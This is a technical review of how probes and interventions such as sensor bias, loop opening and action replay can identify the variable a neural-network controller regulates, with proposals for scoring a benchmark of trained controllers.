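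*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, but a probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe decoded the count accurately from the same patches, but their activations no longer influenced the answer. Probing a controller would lead to similar mistakes for different reasons. The controlled variable would be hard to decode because it varies too little, while the disturbance would be easy to decode because it mirrors the action.

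Shen and colleagues propose an encoding probe to address the problem of correlated features. It does the reverse of a decoding probe, predicting the activations from a set of known variables. The researcher then removes one variable at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which contributes more to the activations.

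An encoding probe would have trouble with a control loop because p = o + d. If the researcher includes all three variables, removing any one changes nothing, since the other two determine it exactly. If the researcher includes only p and d, the method measures each one's contribution by the variance it explains, and p, the controlled variable, explains very little.

### Tests on networks trained by feedback

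A direct test would train a network to control a known variable and then, without changing the network, compare probe scores with and without control. A brief search found no such test. The calculated scores of 0.99, 0.16 and −4.3 therefore remain predictions about trained networks, although several studies are relevant to parts of the argument.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide clear evidence in *Encoded but Not in Control* that a robot's controller can hold decodable information without acting on it. They studied four robot policies that choose movements from camera images and a written instruction. In scenes with several reachable objects, they changed the instruction to name a different object. Linear probes accurately recovered the newly named object from the policies' activations, but in simulation the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the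 new one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

In control terms, the instruction was meant to set the reference. A researcher who relied on the probe would have named the wrong goal. This study does not test the effect of low variance, because the experimenters varied the decoded object.

*SleepWalking* comes closer, since it probes a controller that keeps a legged robot walking. The controller's reward penalises tilting and vertical movement of the body, so a well-trained controller should keep both small. But training also rewarded the network for making selected physical variables recoverable from its activations. *SleepWalking* therefore shows that information a network has learned to keep can remain decodable close to the action output, but it doesn't show what ordinary feedback training would preserve. The high decoding score for the previous action is also unsurprising, because that action is one of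 the network's inputs.

Averaging probe scores can hide the effect. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) probes video representations for 24 properties of a simulated body, including its height, orientations and velocities, and reports the average R². If 20 properties scored 0.95 and four well-controlled ones scored 0.16, the average would be 0.82, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the probe had decoded those four poorly.

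*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) studies a nearly suitable test system. Ger and Barak trained networks of 100 units to bring a moving mass to a target and hold it there, giving each network only the mass's position. The networks first learned to push against the position error, which made the mass oscillate more and more widely. They controlled it stably only after learning to infer its velocity. Ger and Barak base this account on the networks' behaviour and a mathematical analysis of the loop, not on a decoding probe for position.

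A probe would probably find the position easily in their set-up. Each episode starts with the mass at a random position and velocity, and no further disturbance acts on it, so the position varies a lot at first and very little once the network has brought the mass to the target. A single R² for whole episodes would mostly reflect the early movement. Scoring the beginning and the end separately would come closer to comparing poor control with good control.

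The prediction also assumes that the encoding stays the same when control stops, which is true of the linear example but may not be true of a trained network. The outputs of the units in Ger and Barak's networks level off at large inputs, so an activation that follows small changes in p closely may hardly respond to large ones. If someone disabled control and p varied widely, the probe's score might rise less than calculated.

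Training may also shape the encoding itself. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's choices determine which features occur together in its training data, and therefore which features can share a direction with little interference. In its experiments, agents with the same capacity but different initial preferences developed different patterns of interference. Similarly, if large deviations in p are rare during training, there is little pressure on the network to encode them accurately. It still has to respond to small deviations, because control depends on them. Comparing two networks trained under different conditions would therefore mix differences in encoding with differences in the variance of p, whereas recording one trained network under both conditions keeps its weights fixed.

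## Which interventions reveal the controlled variable?

In Kennaway's simulated loop, a probe can easily decode the disturbance but can barely decode the controlled variable. Interventions reverse this ranking. Adding a constant to the perceptual signal moves the controlled variable to a new value, where it stays, but the controller cancels the same constant when it is added to the action, which mirrors the disturbance. The predictions below come from the loop equations unless a source is named.

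### Biasing the sensor

Suppose a sensor reads too high by a constant amount b. The perceptual signal is then p + b, and the integrating controller follows

do/dt = k[r − (p + b)].

The action stops drifting on average only when p + b equals r, so the controlled variable p settles at r − b. This is why the candle in Kennaway's example cools the rest of the room.

In his first simulation, r is 0 and k is 100 per second. A bias of 0.5 would move p to −0.5 in about a twentieth of a second. This shift is about twelve times p's normal standard deviation of 0.043 and would be obvious in a plot. The action also shifts by 0.5, but that is only half its normal standard deviation. p normally varies so little that a probe misses it, which also makes a shift in p easy to see.

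A much smaller bias would be enough. Without a bias, p is the action's rate of change divided by −k, so its average over a run of length T is

[o(0) − o(T)] / kT.

Over ten seconds, this average has a standard deviation of 0.0014. A bias of 0.01, about a quarter of p's normal standard deviation, would shift the average by about seven of its own standard deviations.

In an integrating controller, the gain affects how fast p moves but not how far. The proportional heater with a gain of 9, by contrast, removes only nine tenths of any disturbance, so one degree of sensor bias moves the room by 0.9 degrees.

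Biasing a sensor also shows whether it measures the controlled variable or the disturbance. Suppose the integrating thermostat has an outdoor thermometer too, and lowers the heating by one degree for every degree the outdoor reading rises. If the outdoor thermometer develops a constant bias, the heating is off by a constant amount at first, and the integrator then corrects it. If the indoor thermometer develops the same bias, the room stays at the wrong temperature for as long as the bias lasts.

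### Changing the action

An integrating controller stores a running total and uses it as its action. A researcher can change that total, or can leave it alone and add to its effect on the room, for example with an electric heater running at constant power.

When someone switches on the electric heater, the room warms by c and then recovers, as it did after someone opened a window. After a time t, c × e^(−kt) of the change remains, so with k = 100 per second less than 1% is left after a twentieth of a second. A one-off change to the stored total also moves p by c, and p recovers at the same rate. The stored total then returns to its old value, but with the electric heater running it stays lower by c.

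The table gives the predictions for a change of 0.5 in Kennaway's loop.

| Change | Controlled variable p | Stored action |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to the perceptual signal | moves to −0.5 and stays | falls by 0.5 |
| Lower the reference by 0.5 | moves to −0.5 and stays | falls by 0.5 |
| Add a constant 0.5 to the action's effect | jumps by 0.5, then returns | falls by 0.5 |
| Add 0.5 to the stored action once | jumps by 0.5, then returns | jumps by 0.5, then returns |
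| Add 0.5 to a copy of p that the controller does not use | no change | no change |

Researchers who steer neural networks often add the same vector to the activations at every time step. This can be misleading in a network that carries its activations forward in time. If the vector changes the stored action, each addition joins the running total, and the controller has to keep removing it. With Kennaway's time step of a thousandth of a second, adding 0.5 at every step would hold p at 5, as if someone had raised the reference to 5. A fair test of the action signal would add the constant to the action as the network sends it out, rather than to the stored action.

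### When an intervention has no effect

A researcher studying a trained network does not know in advance which activations carry the perceptual signal. Fitting a probe for p and adding the bias along the direction it finds can work only if the network uses that direction.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested how often probe directions affect behaviour during the training of language models. It covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. From the earliest point, 1,000 training steps, linear probes separated the two values of the target variable almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

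Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations, measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer, and compared it with the change from random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the correct answer. It pushed the model toward the correct answer in only one, and that effect was gone by the next stage. Larger additions did not help in the combinations where the original addition had no effect.

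Xun describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal, but the experiment gives little evidence that they become causal at all. It may have missed some small effects, because the measurement noise in the two largest models exceeded the biggest effect found in any model. A smaller repeat on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results. All of these are language models, so the results are little help in estimating how often the problem would occur in a controller, but they show that an almost perfect probe can find a direction that is useless for steering, as the least-squares probes of Emneby and colleagues also did.

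When changing an activation in a control loop has no effect on p, the network may not use that activation, or the controller may have cancelled the change. Measuring the controller's action can tell the two apart. If the controller is cancelling a constant, its stored action has shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, whereas nothing else changes if the network does not use the activation.

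### Sensor or reference?

Lowering the reference by b and adding a sensor bias of b both move the controlled variable to r − b, and both change the action by the same amount at the same speed. Someone who observes only the room temperature and the heating therefore cannot tell whether a colleague warmed the thermostat or turned down the dial. The same problem arises inside a network when a researcher changes an activation and p moves, because that activation could carry the perceptual signal, the reference or the error.

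To tell the perceptual signal, the reference and the error apart, the researcher can open the loop. In a simulator, this means freezing the actions, so that the controller's response no longer affects what it senses, and then varying the room temperature. Activations that carry the perceptual signal or the error change with the temperature, while those that carry the reference do not. Turning the dial that sets the target changes the reference and the error but not the perceptual signal. If training has fixed the target in the network's weights, the researcher can't vary it this way, so the error and the perceptual signal remain indistinguishable.

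The researcher can replay actions recorded in another episode instead of freezing the actions. This keeps the actions within their usual range, but they no longer match the disturbance. In Kennaway's loop, freezing the action would raise the standard deviation of p from 0.043 to 1. Replaying an old action would raise it to about 1.4, because p would then be the sum of two unrelated signals of equal size. The new episode must have a different disturbance, because in a deterministic simulator, replaying the actions against the original disturbance would reproduce the original episode.

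Opening the loop also affects the controller, because the integrator keeps adding up errors it can no longer correct. An error of 1 lasting one second changes the stored action by 100, a hundred times its normal standard deviation. Researchers should therefore keep open-loop runs short or compare only signals that come before the integrator.

### Replaying actions in a wind tunnel

In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran a replay test on a physical system. They put a box-shaped model vehicle, 60 centimetres long, with two motor-driven flaps at its rear edges, in a wind tunnel. A neural network received pressure readings from 64 points on the back of the vehicle and set the flaps a hundred times a second. It learned by trial and error over 300 episodes of 40 seconds each, and its reward was the energy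 saved by lower drag minus the energy used by the flaps.

At a wind speed of 15 metres per second, the trained network reduced drag by 3.64% and raised the pressure on the back of the model by 7.20%. The uncontrolled wake leans to one side, switches irregularly to the other, and sheds vortices several times a second. The network stopped the switching and weakened the vortex shedding.

A network could also reduce drag without responding to the wake, by holding the flaps at a good angle or moving them in a fixed pattern. A more standard learning method in the same tunnel settled on nearly fixed angles and reduced drag less. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the flap movements from one run and replayed them in another that started from a different wake state. The replayed movements did not reproduce the drag reduction or the energy savings, and the switching and vortex shedding continued.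 Zhang and colleagues report this in words and graphs but give no number for the drag during the replay.

The replay is good evidence that the network depends on feedback, but it does not identify the controlled variable. One candidate is the sideways centre of pressure on the back of the model, which the network kept near the middle although the reward did not include it. To test this, someone could add a constant bias to the pressure readings on the left side only. A network that controlled the centre of pressure would shift the real centre until the altered readings balanced.

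### Robots that misread an object's position

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, applied a persistent sensor error to simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks. The networks had learned to fit a nut over a peg and to pick up a can and move it, by imitating 200 human demonstrations of each task. Malili trained some networks on accurate object positions and others on positions with random errors of about 6, 12 or 24 millimetres. Some networks were diffusion policies, which generate a series of movements by gradually refining random noise, and the others were ordinary feedforward networks.

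Malili used two measures of how strongly each network relied on the position reading. For the open-loop measure, α, Malili shifted the reading by 5 millimetres in each direction at recorded moments from the demonstrations and calculated how much the network's next movements changed, compared with those of a network trained on accurate readings. For the closed-loop measure, ρ, the network ran the arm for a whole episode with the reading off by a constant 10 millimetres. Malili then calculated how far the gripper's position when it closed had moved per millimetre of error, again relative to the network trained on accurate readings.

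The two measures differed widely. Diffusion policies trained on the can task with 12-millimetre noise had an α of 0.25, so they seemed to ignore three quarters of a reading error. When they ran the arm themselves, ρ was 0.85. In all 24 networks trained with noise, ρ was higher than α. Fifteen of these networks met conditions Malili had set in advance, mainly that the network was competent and that its α was low enough for the comparison to be informative. Eight followed the false reading fully, by a criterion that required ρ to be at least 0.80, and the other seven followed it partly. Malili had predicted that all fifteen would follow it fully, and so calls the result mixed.

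The difference arises because people steer the arm towards the object, so in the demonstrations the arm's position indicates where the object is. A network trained on noisy readings learns to rely partly on the arm's position. With recorded data, this protects it from a false reading, because a person who could see the real object moved the arm. But when the network moves the arm, the arm's position reflects the network's earlier response to the false reading. Until the gripper touches the object, the network receives the same inputs as if its readings were accurate and the object were 10 millimetres from its real position.

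The integrating loop shows a similar difference between immediate and lasting effects. Halving the gain k halves the action's immediate response to a sensor bias b, but p still eventually moves by the full −b. A slow controller may not complete that move if the run is too short. Something similar may have happened in the three feedforward networks that followed the false reading only partly, since they also moved only 60% to 81% of the way when Malili moved the real object. Malili did not run that check on the diffusion policies, so the four that partly followed the false reading may have kept some protection against it.

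Open-loop measurements can therefore mislead us about how a controller will behave. Among the diffusion policies on the can task, lower α went with lower success even when the readings were accurate. Networks trained without noise always succeeded, while those trained with the most noise had the lowest α and succeeded 22% of the time. The training noise itself may be the cause, since it predicted success as well as α did. All the experiments were in simulation, with two training runs for each set-up.

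Malili's results fit a network that controls the gap between gripper and object and has a biased sensor for that gap. They fit equally well if the network controls the gripper's position and uses the object reading to set the reference for that position. Also biasing the robot's reading of its own gripper position would not distinguish these two possibilities, because both predict the same movement.

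### Kennaway's objection

Kennaway argues that controlled variables cause trouble for interventions as well as correlations. Many causal methods define an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its other causes. An experimenter can do this to a controlled variable only by overpowering the controller.

Suppose an industrial chiller holds the heated house at 60°F while the dial is at 65°F. With k = 2.6 per hour, the thermostat would raise the heating's contribution by 13 degrees every hour until the furnace reached its limit. The chiller would set the temperature, but the house would no longer be working normally, so the experimenter might learn little about how it usually works. A weaker chiller would only add another disturbance for the thermostat to cancel. Kennaway compares this to attaching a prosthesis to the causal graph instead of performing surgery on it.

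Opening the loop prevents the controller from correcting anything. An open-loop run can show which activations follow the sensor, but it is poor evidence of how the controller behaves in normal use.

Sensor bias largely avoids the objection because it adds a disturbance. The perceptual signal is o + d + b, so b disturbs it just as d does, and the controller cancels b by lowering its action. But b doesn't affect the room, so the lower action makes the room colder. p shifts because the controller is correcting for b while the loop works normally. The Test for the Controlled Variable also relies on added disturbances, and Kennaway notes that they must be small and slow enough for the system to handle.

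### Activations outside the normal range

Another risk of changing a network's activations is putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that several common methods do this. In its geometric example, normal activations fill a disc, and combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal by itself.

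Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In the pernicious case, the intervention may produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network never otherwise uses, and the researcher would wrongly take this as support for a theory of how the network works.

Small, slow changes reduce this risk in a control loop. A sudden bias of 0.5 would push the perceptual signal twelve standard deviations from its usual value, although the controller would soon bring it back. If the bias grew steadily over ten seconds, the controller would keep up, and the perceptual signal would never be off by more than about 0.0005, or roughly 1% of its normal standard deviation. But p would still end up at −0.5, so any activation that carries the true reading before the bias is added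 would be far outside its normal range. A final bias of only 0.01 keeps every signal in the loop within its usual range and is still detectable within ten seconds.

Small interventions sometimes fail in language models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports steering vectors that did little at the size of a typical natural change in activation, but were effective at 77 times that size in one model and 26 times in another. Small interventions work better on an integrating controller, because it keeps responding to a small constant bias until p has moved by the full amount of the bias.

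The best strength also varies between tasks in robot control. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steered a robot policy by adding the average change that further training had produced in its activations. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 82.8% without steering, 88.2% with half the change added and 73.2% with twice the change. On another set, twice the change worked best and raised success from 95.4% to 98.8%. A researcher therefore has to try several strengths. In the simple loop, p should move in proportion to the bias, so a sudden departure from a straight line would suggest that a larger bias had pushed something outside its normal range.

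An intervention can keep activations close to normal and still work through an abnormal route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to changes in the activations. They then tested whether two measures of distance from normal activations could identify interventions that had succeeded only through a hidden pathway. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", both measures did worse than chance in every model, because successes through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes.

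In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units operating outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on one task. For that intervention, the search for a direction had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen also had some success with a check that forces units in later layers to stay within their normal ranges and tests whether the intervention still works. The check was much less reliable when every unit was already within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

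According to *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fixed changes to activations often disrupt a robot's task because they do not adapt as the robot's surroundings change. Its method instead measures how far some quantity, such as height, is from a chosen target and keeps adjusting the activations to reduce the difference. This may make steering more effective, but it would spoil a test for the controlled variable, because the researcher's own feedback loop would make the quantity resist disturbances whether or not the network controlled it.

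## How should a benchmark with a known controlled variable be built and scored?

To compare methods for finding controlled variables, researchers need a benchmark with a set of trained controllers and an answer key that names the variable each one controls. They could then run a probe or an intervention on every controller and count how often it picks the right variable. This is difficult because the key can easily be wrong and recordings of normal running tend to favour the wrong answer. The calculated scores below use the loop equations with a reading noise of 0.1, as before.

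### Is the answer key right?

The reward doesn't establish which variable a network controls, so it isn't enough to fill in the answer key. Suppose a network heats a house, receives temperature readings from the hall and the living room, and earns reward for keeping the living room at 65°F. The same furnace heats both rooms and the same weather cools them, so the network could do almost as well by controlling the hall temperature. A key that listed the living-room temperature would then be wrong.

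Suppose both temperatures would vary with a standard deviation of 10°F without heating, and the network cuts this to 0.43°F in whichever room it controls, a control ratio of 23.2. Slow draughts add 0.2°F of independent variation to the living room. The average squared error in the living room is then 0.23 if the network controls the hall, about 0.19 if it controls the living room, and 100 if it controls neither. The reward is therefore almost the same for the two networks. Even when the network controls the hall, the living room has a control ratio of 21, which looks like excellent control.

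The designer can find out which temperature the network controls by disturbing only one room. Suppose a portable heater warms the living room by five degrees and doesn't affect the hall. A network that controls the living room's temperature turns the furnace down until the living room is back at 65°F, which leaves the hall five degrees too cold. A network that controls the hall's temperature does nothing, so the living room stays at 70°F. If the network instead controls a weighted average of the two readings, with weight w on the living room, the living room ends up 5 × (1 − w) degrees too warm and the hall 5w degrees too cold. The designer can then work out w from the thermometers, and should enter the weighted average in the key.

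The moving mass in Ger and Barak's experiments is another case where the training objective leaves the answer open. Their loss adds the squared position to the squared velocity. To summarise what a network does, they fitted

u ≈ −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity

to its trajectories, where u is the push it applies. At each step, the simulator adds the velocity to the position and the push to the velocity. It follows from these rules that a controller obeying the fitted equation exactly brings the mass to rest at the target only if

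0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2.

If k₂ is zero and k₁ is positive, the mass oscillates more and more widely, as it did early in training. If k₁ is zero and k₂ lies between 0 and 2, the mass comes to rest wherever it is, so the controller controls velocity but not position. The loss function is the same in every case. A designer could use the fitted values as a first check on the key, although Ger and Barak point out that the fit is only approximate for nonlinear networks.

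Training loss is an even worse guide if the network learned by imitation. Ger and Barak trained a second network, with the same design and starting weights, to copy a teacher's outputs on random inputs. Its copying error fell by a factor of about ten, while its error when steering the mass fell by a factor of about ten thousand, with a sharp peak along the way. The copying error therefore barely reflected the network's change from a useless controller to a good one.

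The designer therefore has to apply the Test for the Controlled Variable to every controller before anyone probes it. The test requires pushing the moving mass throughout the episode, because Ger and Barak's mass receives no pushes after its random start. The comparison without control also needs a fixed duration. A coasting mass drifts further the longer it runs, so its control ratio would otherwise depend on when the recording stopped.

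A designer should also leave out cases in which success needs no control. Allchin's hidden machines provide a model for this. At each step a symbol moves the machine to a new state, and the agent chooses that symbol about half the time, while chance chooses it otherwise. The agent earns a reward only if the machine finishes in one of certain states. Because Allchin knows the machine's rules, he can calculate the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end:

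value now = c × (best value one step later) + (1 − c) × (average value one step later),

where c is the probability that the agent chooses. In one task, random play already did as well as the best possible agent, so success there would have revealed nothing. For a set of randomly generated machines, Allchin kept only those where the best agent's success rate was more than 0.08 above random play. The equivalent for a controller is a minimum control ratio.

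The key can also include more detail than the task requires. The controller of an on-off furnace only has to detect whether the room is below the setting, so it would be unfair to mark it down for not storing the temperature to a hundredth of a degree. Allchin checked for this problem by merging states that were interchangeable for an agent playing optimally and scoring the probes again. None of his 153 classifications changed.

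### Which recordings identify the controlled variable?

With a reliable key, the designer can choose what to record. The table gives five options for Kennaway's integrating loop, where the disturbance d has a standard deviation of 1. The R² column is for a probe that reads an activation equal to p plus noise. Where the reference r moves, it varies as much as d and independently of it. The replayed actions come from an episode with a fixed reference and a different disturbance.

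| Recording | Standard deviation of p | R² for p | Correlation of p with r | Correlation of p with d | Correlation of p with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, r fixed | 0.043 | 0.16 | – | 0.04 | −1 |
| Normal running, r moving | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Action frozen, r fixed | 1.0 | 0.99 | – | 1 | −1 |
| Unrelated actions replayed, r fixed | 1.4 | 0.995 | – | 0.71 | −1 |
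| Unrelated actions replayed, r moving | 1.4 | 0.995 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.82 |

Normal running with a fixed reference hides p. Moving the reference r reveals p but makes it almost identical to r. Freezing the action makes p identical to d, apart from a constant, so an outdoor thermometer's signal would score as well as an indoor one's. Replaying unrelated actions separates p from d, which then accounts for only half of p's variance. But while r is fixed, no probe can distinguish p from the error e.

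The next table shows how well a probe could predict p from an activation that actually carries something else.

| The activation carries | Normal running, r moving | Actions replayed, r fixed | Actions replayed, r moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| r | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0.00 | 0.995 | 0.66 |
| d | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the action applied to the room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

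Two recordings are enough to identify p among these signals. One records normal running with a moving reference, and the other records replayed actions with a fixed reference. Only an activation that carries p scores well on both. Frozen actions could replace the replayed ones, because an activation that carries d already fails in normal running. A single recording can also work if the designer replays actions while moving the reference. The error then has the next-highest score after p, at 0.66.

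Fitting a probe on one recording and testing it on the other is more informative than fitting a new probe each time. Suppose a layer has one activation that carries p and another that carries r, each with its own noise. A probe fitted during normal running with a moving reference gives them weights of 0.58 and 0.42 and scores 0.99. When the designer replays the actions with r fixed, the same probe scores 0.82, because r, which supplied almost half of its prediction, no longer moves. If the layer carried only r, a probe fitted the same way would drop to about zero on the replay.

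If a network holds r and e in separate activations but never computes p, a linear probe can still predict p accurately in all five recordings by subtracting one from the other. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show which signals the network uses. The recordings also cannot separate the hall from the living room, because the two temperatures move together in all of them. Separating them requires a disturbance that affects only one room.

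### Holding the body still

Another way to separate correlated signals is to feed the network made-up inputs in which one signal changes and the others stay fixed. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) does this with a virtual rat trained to imitate recordings of real rats. Its encoder turns the body's state and the next few target movements (the goal) into 16 numbers. A decoder turns those numbers and the body's state into forces on the joints.

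In ordinary recordings, the goal and the body state are closely related. A rat halfway up on its hind legs will probably keep rising, so a probe could predict the goal from posture alone. To prevent this, the test held the body state fixed at each of 20,000 moments and paired it with 32 goals from other moments with similar postures. It picked one goal at random, sampled the 16 numbers from the encoder, whose output is partly random, and identified the goal that made those numbers most probable. This was the correct goal 69.4% of the time, against 3.1% by chance. The correct goal was among the five most probable 94.6% of the time, against 15.6% by chance.

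This test needs no trained probe because the encoder supplies the probabilities, so it avoids the problems with weights and penalties that affect regression. It also tests only single moments, with no feedback from action to body. The result is not very surprising, because the goal is one of the encoder's inputs, and changing it produced about half the variation in the 16 numbers (49.7%).

In control terms, however, the virtual rat's goal is an error rather than a reference, because it is the difference between the target posture and the current one. With the body held still, the target and the difference determine each other, so the test could not show which of them the 16 numbers encode. To find out, a designer would also have to move the body while keeping the target fixed.

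### How should the scores treat good and poor controllers?

If C is the control ratio, the variance of the controlled variable is var(d)/C². A probe with mean squared error M therefore has

R² = 1 − C² × M / var(d).

For a given accuracy in degrees, the shortfall from a perfect score grows with the square of the control ratio. If two networks encode p identically but have control ratios of 2 and 23.2, probes fitted to them during normal running with a fixed reference score 0.96 and 0.16, respectively. A benchmark that used only on-policy data would rank the poor controller first, and a developer could improve a network's ranking by making it control less well.

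Reporting the error in degrees solves this problem but creates the opposite one, because a probe that has learned nothing then looks far more accurate on the good controller. If it always predicts the average, it is typically off by 0.5 degrees with the poor controller and by only 0.043 degrees with the good one. A fair report therefore needs the absolute error, R² and the control ratio, and the designer should also score the probe on a recording where p moves freely.

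One control ratio may not be enough if a network handles slow changes better than fast ones. Ger and Barak also trained networks to follow a moving target whose path combined several frequencies. The networks learned the slow components before the faster ones, and their control of the slowest component got worse for a while as they learned the next. An overall ratio would hide these changes, so for such tasks the benchmark should give a separate ratio for each frequency.

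Control quality also needs its own column because it doesn't predict what a probe will find. Across Allchin's tasks, the shortfall in reward was only weakly related to the probe's advantage over guessing the most common state (rank correlation −0.29). Among nine tasks in which the agent was clearly below the optimum, that advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Some of these agents had not learned the state, while others played badly even though the state was easy to decode.

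### When a probe score falls during training

The designer can vary the gain without retraining the network. In a simulator, doubling the effect of every action doubles the gain of an integrating loop. The scores below are for the jagged disturbance used earlier, whose memory fades at a rate of 1 per second.

| Gain k | Control ratio | R² for p, normal running | R² for d, read from the action | R² for p, action frozen |
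|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As the gain rises, the controlled variable becomes harder to decode and the disturbance becomes easier. Their scores are equal at a gain of 10. The last column shows that the network encodes p the same way in every row.

Training could produce the same pattern, since a network's responses usually become more effective as it learns to control. A researcher who probed copies saved during training, each in normal running, might conclude that the network represents the controlled variable at first and then gradually replaces it with the disturbance, even though only the range of p had changed.

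Of course, a network can also lose information during training. To tell the difference, the researcher can measure the reading noise while the action is frozen and use it to predict the score in normal running. If the noise has variance s², the prediction is

R² = 1 / [1 + C² × s² / var(d)].

A score close to this value needs no further explanation. If the noise measured with the action frozen grows from one saved copy to the next, the encoding itself has deteriorated.

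The virtual rat is an example of a real change. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* repeats the fixed-body test on 50 saved copies of the encoder. The information about the goal fell from 2.5 to 1.9 bits and then rose to 3.6, out of a possible 5. These changes followed the schedule of a penalty on the encoder's use of the goal. The information fell while the penalty was strong, rose as it weakened, and levelled off when the penalty stopped changing. Better or worse control is an unlikely explanation because the test itself supplies the competing goals.

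Allchin's preliminary work with a language model is harder to interpret. He trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to steer a machine that counts in sevens. In one run, two copies saved 15 training steps apart earned 96% and 86% of the best possible reward, but the probe's accuracy was 1.00 for the earlier copy and 0.46 for the later one. In another run, the agent's reward fell to 6% of the optimum while the probe's accuracy was still 0.78, where chance was between 0.14 and 0.20. The encoding may have changed, or the agents may have visited different states. Probing every copy on the same recordings would help separate these explanations.

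### A narrow range can also flatter a probe

The continuous loop might suggest that on-policy data always make a representation look worse. Allchin found the reverse with some of his machines. He measured how much of the available improvement a probe achieved,

recovery = (accuracy − share of the most common state) / (1 − share of the most common state).

If the machine is in one state 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.5. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated machines and counted a failure when average recovery was below 0.5. Probes of the agents' own play failed on 106 machines. When he ran the same networks on random play, which resembles replaying unrelated actions, the probes failed on 112.

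Ten of those failures were new, and Allchin attributes them to agents that had spent most of their time in a narrow set of states. Presumably the agents' choices made the state easier to guess from the last few symbols, so the probe could do well without the network keeping an accurate count. On a machine that tracks remainders after division by five, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agent's own play to 0.26 on random play. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was mostly that they visited some states much more often than others.

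The difference from the heated house comes partly from the measure. R² falls as the temperature's range shrinks, but two neighbouring states of a machine stay just as different, and having fewer likely states can make the right one easier to guess. A designer therefore can't assume that on-policy scores are too low and correct them upward, and the benchmark needs the second recording in either case.

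### Decoys

The benchmark should include several plausible alternatives to the controlled variable, because a method given only the right variable cannot select a wrong one. Each alternative should be one that a method would select if it made a particular mistake.

| Decoy | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Disturbance | naming whatever the action mirrors |
| Reference | naming the instructions instead of what follows them |
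| Action | naming the network's own output |
| A correlated variable, such as the temperature of another room | naming anything that moves with p |
| An uncontrolled variable that varies as little as p | naming whatever is steady |

With these five decoys, a method that guesses at random is right for one controller in six. Some controllers should also have no controlled variable, such as a network that runs the heating on a fixed timetable. The correct answer for these is "none". Without such cases, the benchmark would never penalise a method for reporting a controlled variable where there is none.

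The steady, uncontrolled variable can also help show whether low variance alone explains p's low score. If the network encodes this decoy with the same reading noise as p, its R² in normal running is also 0.16, and low variance is enough to explain both scores. If the decoy scored 0.90 and p scored 0.16, variance could not be the whole reason, and the network would have to encode p more weakly or less linearly. The comparison requires the network to encode the decoy, so the designer could reward it for reporting the decoy on a separate output that has no effect on the loop.

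### What should a score be compared with?

A thermostat network receives the room temperature as an input, so decoding it from the network shows little about what the network has learned. A probe on the raw input would score 1 with a perfect sensor, and even an untrained network with random weights usually passes its inputs on in a form that a linear probe can read. The benchmark should report both scores next to the trained network's. An even better design would spread the controlled variable over many sensors, none of which measures it directly, like the pressure readings in the wind-tunnel experiment. The network would then have to combine the readings, and a trained network can do better than an untrained one.

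Pretrained models need the same comparison. Before Allchin trained Qwen2.5-3B on counting in sevens, a probe already identified the state with 0.87 accuracy. A researcher who compared a trained copy's score only with chance would have credited that earlier accuracy to the training.

A low score needs a comparison too, because the network may be unable to hold the variable. Allchin tested this by training the same kind of network to predict the state directly, with the right answer supplied at every step. If that network succeeds, the design can hold the state and the agent failed to learn it. This test needs enough data. For a 20-state machine that checks the digits of product barcodes, it fell short with 10,000 samples and succeeded with 104,000, so a researcher with only the smaller sample might have blamed the network's design.

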